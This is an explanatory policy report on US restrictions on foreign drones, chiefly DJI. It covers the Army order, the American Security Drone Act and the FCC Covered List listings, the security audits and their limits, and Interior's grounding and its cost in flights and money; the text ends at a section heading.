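# Bans on foreign drones: what they cost, what they gained, and what they imply for robots

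## Which bans on foreign drones has the United States imposed?

A drone is an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. American law calls the aircraft, its controller and the radio link between them an uncrewed aircraft system, or UAS. Farmers, surveyors, police forces and wildfire crews fly small ones. Since 2017 the United States has restricted foreign drones, especially Chinese ones, on national security grounds. The first order applied only to soldiers, but the latest rules apply to anyone who wants to sell a new model in the country. In July 2026 the government extended the same method to humanoid and four-legged robots.

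When the restrictions began, Chinese firms, chiefly DJI of Shenzhen, supplied most of the civilian drones that Americans flew, so a rule against Chinese drones affected most of the drones in use. Department of the Interior officials told the Government Accountability Office that no drone in the department's fleet met the new rules on origin and components when its ban took effect (*Federal Lands*, 2024). The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *American Security Drone Act of 2023* (2023) cites an industry analyst's estimate that, as of March 2020, foreign-owned firms whose interests diverge from those of the United States built more than 70% of drones worldwide.

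### Four kinds of restriction

People use the word "ban" for four different rules. A grounding orders an agency to stop flying drones it already owns, so it takes effect immediately. A procurement ban stops government bodies from buying certain products. If they may keep using the drones they have, the fleet shrinks gradually as those drones wear out, which takes about three to five years for a typical Interior Department drone, according to officials GAO interviewed.

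A funding ban attaches a condition to public money. A university that accepts a federal grant may not spend it on a drone from a listed maker, even though the university is not a federal agency and may buy the same drone with its own funds. An authorisation ban restricts sellers. Because drones contain radio equipment, nobody may import or sell a new model in the United States without approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio. If the FCC refuses, nobody may sell the model to any American buyer, public or private. People may keep flying drones they already own.

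### From an Army order to the whole market

The Army acted first, telling its units in August 2017 to stop using DJI products because of security concerns. In May 2018 the Defense Department halted all purchases of off-the-shelf commercial drones, whatever their origin, while it worked out how to handle the cybersecurity risk. Congress then passed a narrower ban on the department's use of Chinese-made drones, in section 848 of the fiscal 2020 defence authorisation act, the yearly statute that sets Pentagon policy. Congress amended the section three years later, and the amended rule covers both operation and procurement, according to the list of governing laws in the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025).

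Interior was the first large civilian case. On 30 October 2019 its leadership stopped all non-emergency drone flights by email. On 29 January 2020 Secretary David Bernhardt signed an order that limited the halt to drones from companies in "adversary" nations and drones with designated components from such companies. The order also stopped purchases of these drones and kept contractors, grantees and other agencies from flying them on Interior land. Emergency flights continued, and Interior counted prescribed burns as emergencies along with wildfires and rescues. The department let its old fleet fly again in October 2022, after an internal review judged the risk low, but GAO found the purchase ban still in place in June 2024.

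Executive Order 13981, which President Trump signed on 18 January 2021, discouraged agencies from buying drones from adversary nations and encouraged them to replace the ones they had. This was milder than a ban, though the order often appears on lists of drone bans. That same month, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, went further and largely stopped agencies from buying any drones, according to the Senate committee.

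In 2023, states began to restrict which drones their own agencies could fly. Florida's rule made police and fire departments stop flying Chinese drones they had already bought. That December, Congress passed the American Security Drone Act, which Daleo, a reporter for the aviation magazine *Flying*, described as a ban on "the world's most popular drone". The Act applied only to federal agencies and federally funded programmes. As the trade site DRONELIFE (2023) explained while the bill was pending, private owners could still buy and fly any drone they liked.

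That changed for buyers on 22 December 2025, when the FCC added every drone produced in a foreign country to its Covered List, the register of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Nothing on the list can get a new approval. The FCC also listed foreign-produced critical components, which include batteries and motors, according to the law firm Steptoe. It acted on a national security determination, an executive-branch finding that obliges it to act. An earlier defence act had required it only to add equipment from two Chinese makers, DJI and Autel, by 23 December unless a national security agency found otherwise, as the law firm Wiley explains in *In Unexpected First of Its Kind Action FCC Adds All Foreign Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*.

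The government has since loosened that entry in places and proposed to tighten it in others. In January 2026 it exempted drones on the Blue UAS list, the Pentagon's list of vetted drones and components, along with American-made drones whose domestic parts exceed 65% of component cost. In June it exempted toy drones, which must weigh under 150 grams and have no camera or satellite navigation. In July the FCC asked for comment on two plans to stop the import and sale of models it had already approved. Rupprecht Law's *FCC drone import marketing ban*, by an aviation lawyer, explains that the first plan names nine companies, while the second would apply to any foreign-produced drone or component on the Covered List that the FCC classes as "military-grade".

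On 28 July 2026, a week after the second plan, the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. The term covers mobile ground robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines. Robots that already have approval may still be imported and sold, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026).

| Date | Measure | Who must obey | Equipment already owned | Exemptions and end date |
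|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Army order against DJI products | Army units | Units must stop using it | No fixed end; section 848 later covered the same ground |
| December 2019 | Section 848, defence act for fiscal 2020 | Defense Department | No flying, no buying | Counter-drone testing, intelligence work, waivers; no end date |
| October 2019 and January 2020 | Interior's halt, then Secretary's Order 3379 | Interior bureaus, and partners on Interior land | Grounded until October 2022 | Emergency flights; purchase ban still in force in June 2024 |
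| January 2021 | Executive Order 13981 | Federal agencies | May fly; agencies should replace it | Discouragement, not a prohibition |
| From 2023 | State bans, Florida's among them | State and local agencies | Grounded in Florida | Vary by state |
| December 2023 | American Security Drone Act | Federal agencies, contractors, grant recipients | No federal flying from 22 December 2025 | Wildfire, search and rescue, NOAA and others; main bans lapse 22 December 2028 |
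| December 2025 | Covered List entry for drones and components | Anyone seeking approval for a new model | Unaffected | Blue UAS and mostly American drones until 1 January 2028; toys; individual approvals; no end date for the entry |
| July 2026 | Covered List entry for mobile robots | Anyone seeking approval for a new model | Unaffected | Individual approvals from the Pentagon; no end date |

The measures also define "foreign" differently. The Army's order covered one company, and Interior's covered firms from adversary nations. The 2023 Act uses a list of named entities. The FCC's entry depends on where a drone is made, so one made in Japan can be acceptable under the Act and still fail to get approval for sale.

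### How the American Security Drone Act works

President Biden signed the Act on 22 December 2023 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. Everything in it depends on the phrase "covered foreign entity". The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that deals with supply-chain risk in government purchasing, keeps a list of such entities and publishes it on the government's contractor website. The full text, which appears in Rupprecht Law's *American Security Drone Act of 2023*, sets out the categories of company that belong on it:

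- those on the Consolidated Screening List, the government's combined register of parties under trade restrictions;
- those subject to "extrajudicial direction" from a foreign government, in the judgement of the Secretary of Homeland Security;
- those that the Secretary, together with other security officials, finds to be a national security risk;
- those based in China, or under the influence or control of its government or Communist Party;
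- subsidiaries and affiliates of any of these.

DJI is already on the Consolidated Screening List. A company outside China could also qualify under several of the Act's headings.

Three prohibitions depend on the list. Section 1823 forbids federal agencies to buy a drone that a covered entity has manufactured or assembled, and it covers communication links and control components as well as the aircraft. From 22 December 2025, section 1824 forbids agencies to fly such a drone or hire a contractor who does, and section 1825 forbids the use of federal money to buy one or "in connection with the operation" of one. Rupprecht Law calls that last phrase "pretty broad", which seems fair because, on its face, it could stop a grant from paying for spare batteries or a pilot's time even if the recipient bought the drone with other money.

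The procurement rules that implement the Act apply to contracts of any size and treat an extension of an old contract as a new purchase. The government published them as an interim rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 12 November of that year, and they are now in *Subpart 40.2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for federal buying. For grants, agencies must follow a November 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Ensuring Government Use of Secure Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They must write security requirements into both the funding notice and the terms of the award, and then monitor whether recipients comply.

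The exemptions are wide. Federal agencies may buy and fly covered drones as needed for "the full range of wildfire management operations or search and rescue operations", after consulting the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Department of the Interior invoked this exemption in February 2024. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has an exemption for its science and operational missions on the same condition. The departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice may use covered drones for purposes such as counter-drone research and criminal investigations. They may also use a drone that can no longer exchange data with its maker, provided the official granting the exemption finds no other cybersecurity risk. Other exemptions cover aviation safety, accident investigation, intelligence work and tribal emergency services. Any other agency head needs a case-by-case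 waiver, which requires approval from the director of the Office of Management and Budget and notice to Congress.

Under a separate provision, the Act does not stop state and local police and emergency services from buying or flying covered drones with non-federal money. A state that wants its police to stop using Chinese drones has to make its own rule.

An agency exempt from one ban must still follow any stricter rule that applies where it flies. The Act lets NOAA fly covered drones, but Interior refused to let it fly noncompliant ones from Interior land, and NOAA officials told GAO that they defer to Interior there.

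The Act's three main prohibitions expire on 22 December 2028, five years after enactment. Unless Congress renews it, the flying ban will have lasted three years. The expiry clause does not cover a smaller provision that forbids staff to buy covered drones with government purchase cards, but the procurement rules that carry it out lapse on the same day. Section 848 and the FCC's entries do not depend on the Act and would stay in force.

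### Two aims, and a test for each

From early on, officials have defended the bans on grounds of both security and domestic production. When the Department of the Interior grounded its drone fleet, its spokesperson cited "cybersecurity, technology and domestic production concerns" (*Secretary Bernhardt Signs Order Grounding Interior's Drone Fleet for Non-Emergency Operations*, 2020). The order also relied on a June 2019 presidential determination that domestic capacity to make small drones was essential to national defence.

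The Senate committee made the same security and industry arguments for the 2023 Act. It feared that weaknesses in DJI products could let sensitive information reach hostile governments, and it cited a 2019 bulletin in which Homeland Security warned that China obliges its citizens to support national intelligence work. It also wrote that the bill would give American manufacturers time to grow. The determination behind the 2026 robot entry likewise names a cybersecurity risk and a supply-chain risk.

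A drone can serve one of these aims without serving the other. Four departments may use drones that have been modified so they can no longer send data to their maker, which largely meets the security concern but does nothing for American factories. An American-built drone with a poorly protected video link supports domestic production but leaves the security concern largely unmet. OMB addresses the two aims separately. It applies its data-protection requirements to every drone an agency buys, wherever it was made, and in the same memo it invites agencies to consider non-competitive contracts where these are needed to maintain domestic production.

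The Pentagon most plainly distinguished security from industrial concerns in January 2026, in the determination that exempted Blue UAS drones. It found that the drones posed no immediate security risk, but put an end date on the exemption so that it could reassess whether importing them threatened the domestic industry, the law firm Goodwin reports in *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DOW National Security Determination* (2026). The government has since moved that date from the start of 2027 to the start of 2028. A foreign drone can therefore pass security vetting and later lose access to the market for industrial reasons. Conditional approvals, which exempt named products, also combine security and industrial concerns. Makers who seek one must submit a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States, and Steptoe reports that the approval now lasts only while they keep to it.

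Critics have mostly attacked the security aim. *Using Country-of-Origin as a Litmus Test for Drone Security Is Bad Policy* (2022), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argued that an earlier version of the Act would do little for drone security and would deny agencies some of the best drones available. If that is right, the security case fails, but the industrial case could still hold, because a country might accept worse drones for some years to have its own factories.

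The security claim and the industrial claim need different evidence. Testing the security claim requires knowing what a foreign government could have learned or done through the drones, and how much of that the ban prevented. The risk is very different for a drone that counts sea turtles than for one that films a naval base. Testing the industrial claim requires figures on what American firms make, at what price and how well it works, compared with what would have happened without the ban. A rise in American output is not enough, since military orders could have produced it anyway.

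## What security risk do the bans address, and how good is the evidence?

When the FCC listed foreign drones in December 2025, it cited the coming football World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary as reasons to act early. Scientific American's *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Made Drones, Citing National Security Risks* reports that officials feared attacks, disruption and surveillance. Three separate dangers underlie these fears. A drone could send data to a foreign state, someone could interfere with it remotely, or its supplier could stop delivering drones and parts. Each would require a different chain of events, and technical tests can check only some of the steps.

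### What would have to happen for harm to occur

A foreign government gains from a drone's data only if the drone records something the government wants and cannot easily get another way. The data must then leave the operator's equipment, usually through the controller or phone app, which may go online to upload footage, sync flight records or fetch an update. It must reach a computer that the maker or the government can access, and the government must request or steal it.

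Someone can interfere with a drone remotely even if no data leaves the drone. They need a way to send it instructions that it accepts, either over the radio link during a flight or beforehand in a software update, and a reason to interfere at a particular moment. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, lists both unauthorised control of a drone and data theft among the software risks it warns owners about.

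Makers can change drones they have already sold. In January 2025 DJI announced an update that removed the flight restrictions that had kept its drones out of airports, military bases and other sensitive sites, according to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. DJI did this openly and argued that operators are ultimately responsible for where they fly. But a company that can lift a flight restriction by update could in principle impose one, or make a more harmful change.

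A supplier cut-off does damage if users depend on one source, deliveries stop suddenly and nobody can replace them before stocks run out. The dependence is well documented. A Wall Street Journal estimate, cited in Scientific American, gives DJI alone 70% to 90% of the American commercial, local-government and hobby drone market. In a March 2021 letter to the White House science office, the Department of the Interior (2021) reported that it had bought 59% of its 853 drones from American companies, but that none of the 853 met the department's own rules on foreign origin and parts. A Pentagon check of the parts lists of four American drones, also cited in the letter, found heavy reliance on Chinese suppliers for components such as circuit boards.

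China showed that it would use this leverage when it sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in 2024. Supply can also fail for ordinary commercial reasons. The Department of the Interior's *Key Messages and FAQ's* (2019) recounts that the department acquired more than 450 drones from 3D Robotics, an American firm that manufactured in China and stopped making drones shortly after it won the contract. The FCC's listing may also make batteries, controllers and other foreign parts harder to get, which would leave people who already own foreign drones with a milder version of the shortage that officials fear.

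No laboratory test can measure the danger of a cut-off. The published reviews deal mainly with data and, to a lesser extent, with interference.

### What testers found in DJI's drones

DJI's web page *Security Audits & Certifications* lists fifteen reviews and certificates since 2017. Some have little to do with drones. *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (sUAS News, 2026), a critical reading of the whole collection, points out that three cover a robot vacuum cleaner and two cover the management of a cloud service. The table lists six reviews that did test drones. Interior published an account of its own tests in 2019, and its 2021 letter quotes the findings of Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre. The sponsor and drone models for the review by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton come from DJI's *UAS COE Report*. The security firm OnDefend published its review as the *DJI Security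 Assessment* (2026).

| Review | Who asked for it | What testers examined | How | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kivu, 2018 | DJI's outside law firm | Four consumer models and their app | Bought the drones independently; read source code that DJI supplied | Users control which data the drone collects and sends |
| Interior, July 2019 | Interior | Matrice 600 Pro and Mavic Pro, in a special "Government Edition" | 2,245 flights over 15 months; data tests with NASA and other partners | Acceptable for non-sensitive work |
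| Idaho National Laboratory, October 2019 | CISA | Four Interior drones, including those two | Limited-scope information security evaluation | No major concerns about data leakage |
| Booz Allen, 2020 | PrecisionHawk, a drone firm | Both Government Edition models and the Mavic 2 Enterprise | Risk assessment, with a retest after fixes | Low or moderate flaws; no evidence of data reaching China |
| FTI Consulting, 2024 | DJI | Mavic 3 Thermal, its controller and app | Captured network traffic at rest and in flight | Data sent to DJI's own systems stayed in the United States |
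| OnDefend, 2026 | DJI | Air 3S and Matrice 4E, two units of each | Five months of tests on software, circuit boards and radio signals | Ten low-risk flaws; no data sent abroad; no hidden transmitters |

None of these teams found a drone sending data to China, which is evidence against the simplest accusation, that DJI's drones routinely send American users' footage there. In DJI's announcement of the 2026 results, its head of global policy, Adam Welsh, went further and said that technical evidence does not support the concerns behind the FCC's listing. The reviews are not strong enough evidence for that broader claim, for reasons that the testers themselves often give.

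The two reviews by federal bodies largely concern drones that ordinary customers could not buy and fly. Interior had decided in 2015 that standard DJI drones did not meet its data requirements, and a contractor's earlier test had found a data leak. DJI then worked with the department on the Government Edition, which kept the drone from connecting to DJI's servers. Staff loaded updates by hand instead of over the air, according to passages from Interior's technical report quoted in Winter (2019). Interior approved two models in one software configuration, only for missions whose data it could publish anyway. It called this an interim solution because it would have to repeat its tests for every update. Interior's work therefore supports the claim, which neither side emphasizes, that the standard drones had a data problem that engineers could largely fix.

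The tests behind the claim that data "stayed in the United States" show only where the data went first. Testers in America record the internet address that a drone's controller connects to and look up its location. They cannot see who can log in to the server or where copies go afterwards. Booz Allen conceded, in a passage that sUAS News quotes, that it is very difficult to verify who holds data in cloud services. OnDefend found that some connections went to American addresses on delivery networks associated with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, and advised DJI to move to services that are more clearly based in the United States. FTI's result covers only traffic to DJI's own systems, and some traffic to other companies went to Germany and Ireland. Kivu found that DJI's app was written to contact different servers when a drone flies in China, so tests in America could not observe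 everything the app does.

Test results have also varied with what was tested. DJI's apps have a setting called Local Data Mode that is supposed to cut the app off from the internet. FTI reported in 2024 that the app sent nothing out with the setting on, in findings that DJI published. OnDefend, which tested newer controllers, found that the setting kept users' flight data from leaving, but that the controller's operating system and other apps could still connect to the internet. It told operators who want complete isolation to turn off the controller's network connection as well. The two findings are compatible because FTI's was about one app, while OnDefend looked at the entire controller. But a police force that read only the 2024 summary could have wrongly believed its controllers were offline.

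During Booz Allen's tests, a Government Edition drone reached commercial servers and downloaded standard software, two things that edition was supposed to prevent. The vendor supplied updates before the results became public, and Booz Allen then stopped classifying either finding as a vulnerability. According to sUAS News, the testers did not re-examine other weaknesses, such as the lack of encryption for stored data. Fixing flaws during a test is good practice, but the headline verdict describes the repaired product, while agencies may have been flying the unrepaired one.

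Sponsorship weakens the evidence, though less than critics suggest. OnDefend bought its consumer units without telling DJI and took the enterprise units from dealers' stock, which makes doctored samples unlikely. The Hill's *No evidence of unauthorized data transfers by top Chinese drone manufacturer* reports that Booz Allen had no business ties with DJI, although Booz Allen's sponsor, PrecisionHawk, was a DJI client, according to DRONELIFE. A bigger worry is that DJI may have released only favorable reports. Kivu worked for DJI's lawyers, so DJI could legally have kept a bad report private, and nobody outside the company knows whether other reports exist. But an unsigned analysis in sUAS News says that none of the documents shows DJI extracting data or hiding a backdoor, a secret way into the system.

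### What government agencies knew when they acted

Agencies restricted DJI drones before they had studied them in depth. According to a Navy memo described in CyberScoop's *Navy letter shows military worried about unknown vulnerabilities in DJI drones*, the Defense Department had "minimal technical information" on the effects of using them and no thorough study of their weaknesses. In October 2019, the month Interior stopped its flights, Homeland Security investigators reported on data leakage but said they could not examine the hardware, software and wireless signals in more depth. A lack of evidence can justify a temporary halt, especially for soldiers, but it is a weaker basis for a rule that lasts for years, because the government could have paid for a thorough study.

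In June 2021 The Hill reported on a Pentagon audit that had found "no malicious code or intent" in two DJI models built for government use and had recommended them to government bodies, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says report that U.S. approved Chinese drone for purchase 'inaccurate'* (2021). On 23 July the department called the report "inaccurate and uncoordinated" in its *Department Statement on DJI Systems*. It said it was reviewing the unauthorised release and repeated that DJI's systems pose potential threats to national security, but it did not say which technical finding was wrong.

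Other security agencies were still buying DJI drones when the Pentagon issued its statement. The Secret Service bought eight three days afterward, and the FBI had bought nineteen a few days earlier, according to purchasing records reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2021). Axios blamed red tape for the slow progress in removing such equipment. The agencies may have judged the risk manageable for their purposes, or nobody may have coordinated policy. Either way, the purchases suggest that not every part of the government saw the danger as urgent.

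### The case for a ban without proof of a leak

Supporters of a ban can accept every result in the table, because their argument rests on what China could require DJI to do. *Petition for Reconsideration of Action in Rulemaking Proceeding*, a 2026 comment urging the FCC to reject DJI's appeal, argues that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires DJI to hand over data whenever Beijing asks. If so, storing data on a server in Virginia protects a customer only as long as nobody at DJI who is subject to Chinese law can access it.

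CISA and the FBI made a similar argument in *Cybersecurity Guidance: Chinese-Manufactured UAS* (January 2024). They warned owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, that Chinese-made drones could expose sensitive information to the Chinese authorities, and recommended ways to reduce the risk to networks and data. The guidance was advisory, so owners remained free to fly the drones. It gives an official judgement about exposure but does not document a theft.

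A few official documents have gone further. According to AIN's *DHS Flags Chinese Drones as Security Risk* (2017), a Homeland Security memo that year alleged that DJI was already giving the Chinese government data from American infrastructure and police, and was choosing its targets to collect more. DJI's vice president of policy told The Hill in 2020 that no such allegation had come with evidence. The 2026 comment to the FCC cites no confirmed case of data reaching Beijing or of DJI hijacking or disabling a customer's drone, though one would have strengthened its argument.

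The supporters' strongest argument is that a software update could make a drone insecure after it has passed testing, and the testers agree. Idaho National Laboratory found no leak but added that this "does not mean it cannot happen". OnDefend states that its assessment "cannot accurately measure security and data privacy into the future", and recommends a full test of every new version of the hardware and firmware (the software built into a device). DJI can change its software several times a year, so a buyer who wanted continuous assurance would have to pay for continuous testing. Interior called the Government Edition unsustainable because of that cost.

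Security certificates can mislead. In 2025, DJI's Romo vacuum cleaner earned a top-tier rating from the testing company UL and two European security certificates. In February 2026, a man tinkering with his own DJI vacuum accidentally gained access to live audio and video from about 7,000 others, according to a news report cited in the comment to the FCC. The certificates had given customers no warning of the flaw. The episode involved vacuums rather than drones, and it points to carelessness, with no sign of espionage. But a state that wanted the footage could have exploited the same flaw without DJI's help.

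The best argument against the bans is in Interior's letter. The department wrote that a ban by country of origin gives makers elsewhere a "free pass", and that attackers could target those supply chains instead. It preferred to set technical requirements for every drone, and noted that the main federal cybersecurity framework has no mention of origin bans. It added that phones, televisions and computers depend on Chinese parts too. Supporters of the bans have to reply that a hostile government can order a supplier to ship a bad update, which is a different risk from a supplier shipping one by accident. That difference justifies extra caution with Chinese drones, but by itself it doesn't establish how much, or whether a farmer needs as much as an air base.

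Other official findings about DJI concern the company more than its products. The Commerce Department restricted exports to it in 2020 over human rights abuses. The Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company in 2022, and DJI failed to overturn that listing in court in September 2025. These findings are grounds for distrusting the company and bear on whether Americans should give it their money, but they are not evidence of what data its drones transmit.

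### How much depends on where the drone flies

Interior is one of the few agencies that have publicly assessed what a foreign government could learn from their drone flights. It used the Defense Department's definition of a "benign" setting, where no sensitive facilities or activities are in view and the data is suitable for public release. By that definition, 99% of its drone flights in 2020 were benign, and it estimated that 98% of the more than 33,000 flights it had made since 2010 were too. Hundreds of millions of people visit Interior's lands each year and are allowed to photograph them, and the department already publishes more than 6 million aerial images online.

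The Department of the Interior's drones also never connected to its network. Staff transferred the data by hand and scanned it for malware. The department reported over 35,000 flights since 2006 with no identified data compromise. In May 2021 it completed the formal review that later allowed the old fleet to fly again. According to GAO, the review concluded that these precautions sufficiently reduced the risk from noncompliant drones, because most of the department's land is open to the public and far from places of national security interest.

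This is good evidence, with two limits. "No identified compromise" means that nobody noticed one, and skilled spies try to avoid detection. The office that ran the drone programme also supplied much of the analysis, and it wanted its drones back. Neither limit weakens the main point much, since a foreign power gains little by stealing pictures of land that anyone may photograph. But 2% of 33,000 flights is still several hundred flights outside benign settings, and Interior's reasoning doesn't show that those were safe.

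The same reasoning implies a greater risk for some other users. A utility that inspects substations with a drone, or a police force that films a raid, records things that are not public. The 2024 guidance was written for infrastructure owners such as utilities. Applying Interior's method across the country would give different answers for different flights. The current rules are mostly based on who made the drone, or where, rather than on what it films.

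### The review that Congress ordered

Congress ordered a security review that could have settled the question and kept DJI and Autel off the Covered List, but section 1709 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 did not name an agency to carry it out. DroneXL (2025), a trade site that campaigns against the bans, reported that DJI wrote to five agencies in March 2025 to ask for the review and received no reply, and that no agency had begun as of 22 November. In May 2026, after the deadline had passed, PetaPixel's *Independent Audit Finds No Security Basis for Restricting DJI in the USA* (2026) reported that no department had carried out the review.

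An interagency body issued the security determination behind the FCC's listing on 21 December 2025, just before the deadline, and the FCC added DJI's and Autel's other communications and video equipment under the 2025 act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The determination covers Japanese crop sprayers as well as Chinese camera drones, so it cannot substitute for an examination of DJI. Supporters of the listing answer that Congress told the FCC to act and that DJI had public opportunities to rebut the evidence. That is a fair legal defence, but it does not settle the technical question of whether DJI's drones are a security risk.

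There is still no publicly documented transfer of American drone data to the Chinese state. Florida said it would have university researchers analyse the drones it confiscated, but had published no results by November 2025.

Classified evidence may fill the gap. The Senate committee noted that the American Security Drone Act lets agencies keep even their inventories of covered drones classified, and DJI may not have seen the interagency deliberations behind its listing, according to the comment to the FCC. Secret proof would explain why the Pentagon rejected the favourable 2021 report without giving reasons, but so would a general distrust of Chinese law, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The government could have reduced the uncertainty without exposing its sources by publishing an unclassified technical review like the one Interior completed in fifteen months.

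## What did the Interior Department's grounding cost in flights, money and data?

The Department of the Interior provides the best evidence of a drone ban's effects, because it recorded its flights and purchases before, during and after the restrictions. In a September 2024 review, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed those records for fiscal years 2017 to 2023. It covered the four Interior bureaus that fly drones most: the Bureau of Land Management, the Fish and Wildlife Service, the National Park Service and the U.S. Geological Survey. GAO checked the records and judged them reliable. It also interviewed officials about the reasons for the numbers, but their explanations need more caution because they come mostly from people who wanted to fly more.

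### How far flights fell

The email that halted non-emergency flying came on 30 October 2019, one month into fiscal 2020. Interior then had 810 drones, according to *The U.S. Interior Department Has Grounded Its Fleet of 800 Drones* (Barrett, 2019). The table combines GAO's counts for the four bureaus with later and department-wide counts from the *FY 2025 DOI Aviation Safety Summary and Annual Report* (2026) by the Office of Aviation Services, which manages Interior's drone fleet.

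| Fiscal year | Land Management | Fish and Wildlife | Park Service | Geological Survey | Four bureaus | Whole department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,712 | 98 | 288 | 1,067 | 4,165 | 4,890 |
| 2018 | 3,621 | 875 | 382 | 3,004 | 7,882 | 9,638 |
| 2019 | 3,643 | 1,340 | 588 | 3,170 | 8,741 | 10,620 |
| 2020 | 1,095 | 192 | 350 | 755 | 2,392 | 2,764 |
| 2021 | 972 | 303 | 521 | 964 | 2,760 | 3,050 |
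| 2022 | 835 | 386 | 715 | 1,594 | 3,530 | 3,780 |
| 2023 | 528 | 689 | 789 | 1,649 | 3,655 | 4,360 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | 6,211 |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 1,897 | 1,664 | 1,299 | 1,658 | 6,518 | 7,993 |

The four bureaus made 73% fewer flights in fiscal 2020 than the year before, and in fiscal 2023 flights were still 58% below the 2019 level. Interior lifted the grounding three weeks into fiscal 2023, yet the bureaus together made only 125 more flights that year than in the previous one, and the Bureau of Land Management flew 37% less. Officials told GAO that the bureaus had too few working drones because they had struggled to find and buy replacements that met Interior's rules.

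If the whole department had kept flying at its 2019 rate, it would have made about 35,600 more flights between fiscal 2020 and 2025 than it did. That estimate may be too low, since flights had grown 10% in 2019 and the bureaus planned to expand. The number of flights is also a rough measure of work, because a few minutes of practice count as much as a survey of an entire marsh, and training and proficiency flights were among the most common in 2025.

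Most of the flying had returned by fiscal 2025, when the department made 25% fewer flights than in 2019. The Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Park Service had passed their 2019 levels, while the Bureau of Land Management and the Geological Survey were at about half of theirs. The remaining gap reflects a smaller fleet. Interior had 567 drones, which flew an average of about 14 times each, compared with 13 in 2019.

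### How much of the drop did the ban cause?

GAO warned against treating the fall in flights as an exact measure of the ban's effect, since other causes may have contributed. The most obvious is the pandemic, which was declared a national emergency in March 2020, four and a half months after the grounding began. GAO examined the flights between those dates and asked officials about the pandemic's role, but its published flight counts are yearly, so readers can't separate the two effects within 2020. The pandemic might have kept crews at home that year, but it can hardly explain why the Bureau of Land Management flew half as often in 2023 as in 2020.

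The ban also reduced flying directly by prohibiting non-emergency flights, which officials told GAO had made up most of Interior's flying. The department told the White House in a March 2021 letter that about 68% of its flights since 2010 had supported science. Losing all of those would have cut flying by roughly two-thirds, and flying across the department fell 74% in 2020. The comparison is only approximate because science flights are not the same as non-emergency flights.

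Exempt flights fell too. According to the letter, drone support for wildfires dropped 64% in fiscal 2020, although the area burned more than doubled. Interior blamed the cancellation of nearly 200 planned purchases and 224 training classes, along with the "chilling effect" of the waiver and reporting process. The pandemic may have contributed here too.

The Park Service is the exception. It followed the same rules but flew 34% more in 2023 than in 2019. Officials attributed the rise to heavy fire years, and fire flights were exempt. Another reason may be that its fleet was young when the grounding began. GAO's purchase records show that the Park Service bought 68 drones from 2017 to 2019, 51 of them in 2019, while the Bureau of Land Management bought 262, only 92 of them in 2019. Together, the other three bureaus flew 65% less in 2023 than in 2019.

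The Park Service's case is another reason to treat the interviews carefully. Its officials told GAO that a shrinking fleet had led them to reduce drone work on fires, but GAO attributes the rise in the service's flights to increased fire work. Both can be true only if the officials were comparing their flying with what the fires required, or were describing cuts after 2023.

### What the replacements cost

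Compliant drones, which meet Interior's rules on origin and components, cost far more than the drones Interior had been buying. The table shows GAO's figures for the number of drones the four bureaus bought and the average price the whole department paid, in 2023 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Drones bought by the four bureaus | Average price across Interior |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 192 | $1,208 |
| 2018 | 236 | $3,678 |
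| 2019 | 264 | $2,768 |
| 2020 | 5 | $2,037 |
| 2021 | 0 | – |
| 2022 | 2 | $14,201 |
| 2023 | 21 | $15,113 |

The average from 2017 to 2020 was about $2,600, so the price rose nearly sixfold. But the department was buying different kinds of drone in the two periods, and very few in the second. The earlier average was pulled down by cheap aircraft such as the Solo, a small camera drone from 3D Robotics, which made up 480 of the 853 drones in an inventory Interior attached to its 2021 letter. GAO obtained a better comparison, between similar drones, from an Interior official. In fiscal 2019, a noncompliant drone fully equipped for aerial ignition, in which the aircraft drops small incendiary devices to start planned fires, cost about $52,000. In fiscal 2024, a similar drone that was compliant except for one component cost about $86,000, or 65% more. Inflation explains some of that increase.

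The extra cost therefore seems moderate for specialised aircraft that were already expensive, but it is probably several times the old price for a basic camera drone. NOAA estimated that compliant models would cost two to six times as much. Some drones also need modifications to comply. Interior officials said one with a noncompliant radio would cost about $8,000 to modify, three times what the department used to pay for an average drone.

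Price alone does not explain why the bureaus bought so few drones. The 264 drones they bought in 2019 for $0.7 million would have cost about $4.0 million at the 2023 average price. Interior calculated that its drones saved $15.7 million in fiscal 2019 compared with traditional methods. Even if the true savings were half that, drones were still worth buying at the higher price. But bureaus pay for drones from their own budgets, and officials from three of the four told GAO that they might not be able to afford enough of them.

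Interior's savings figure works out to nearly $1,500 per flight, so the 7,856 flights lost between 2019 and 2020 would have saved roughly $11.6 million. The actual cash cost was probably lower, because bureaus often cancelled the work and lost the data instead of paying for another method.

Supply and quality problems also held back purchases. Interior had ordered 98 drones in fiscal 2024, but only 46 had arrived by April. Half the fiscal year remained, so this points to delay more than failure, but delays matter for seasonal work. The Park Service ordered fire drones in March 2024 and expected them in October, probably too late for that year's fires. Meanwhile, nearly all of the four bureaus' drones were at least five years old, the upper end of their normal life.

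Officials also told GAO that some early compliant models could not carry specialised sensors, and that propeller problems made early models crash abruptly. By early 2024 they had found more reliable models. Accident figures from the Office of Aviation Services support their account: Interior lost three drones in 7,993 flights in fiscal 2025, and its rate of serious mishaps was less than half the previous year's.

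### The leaked memo of January 2021

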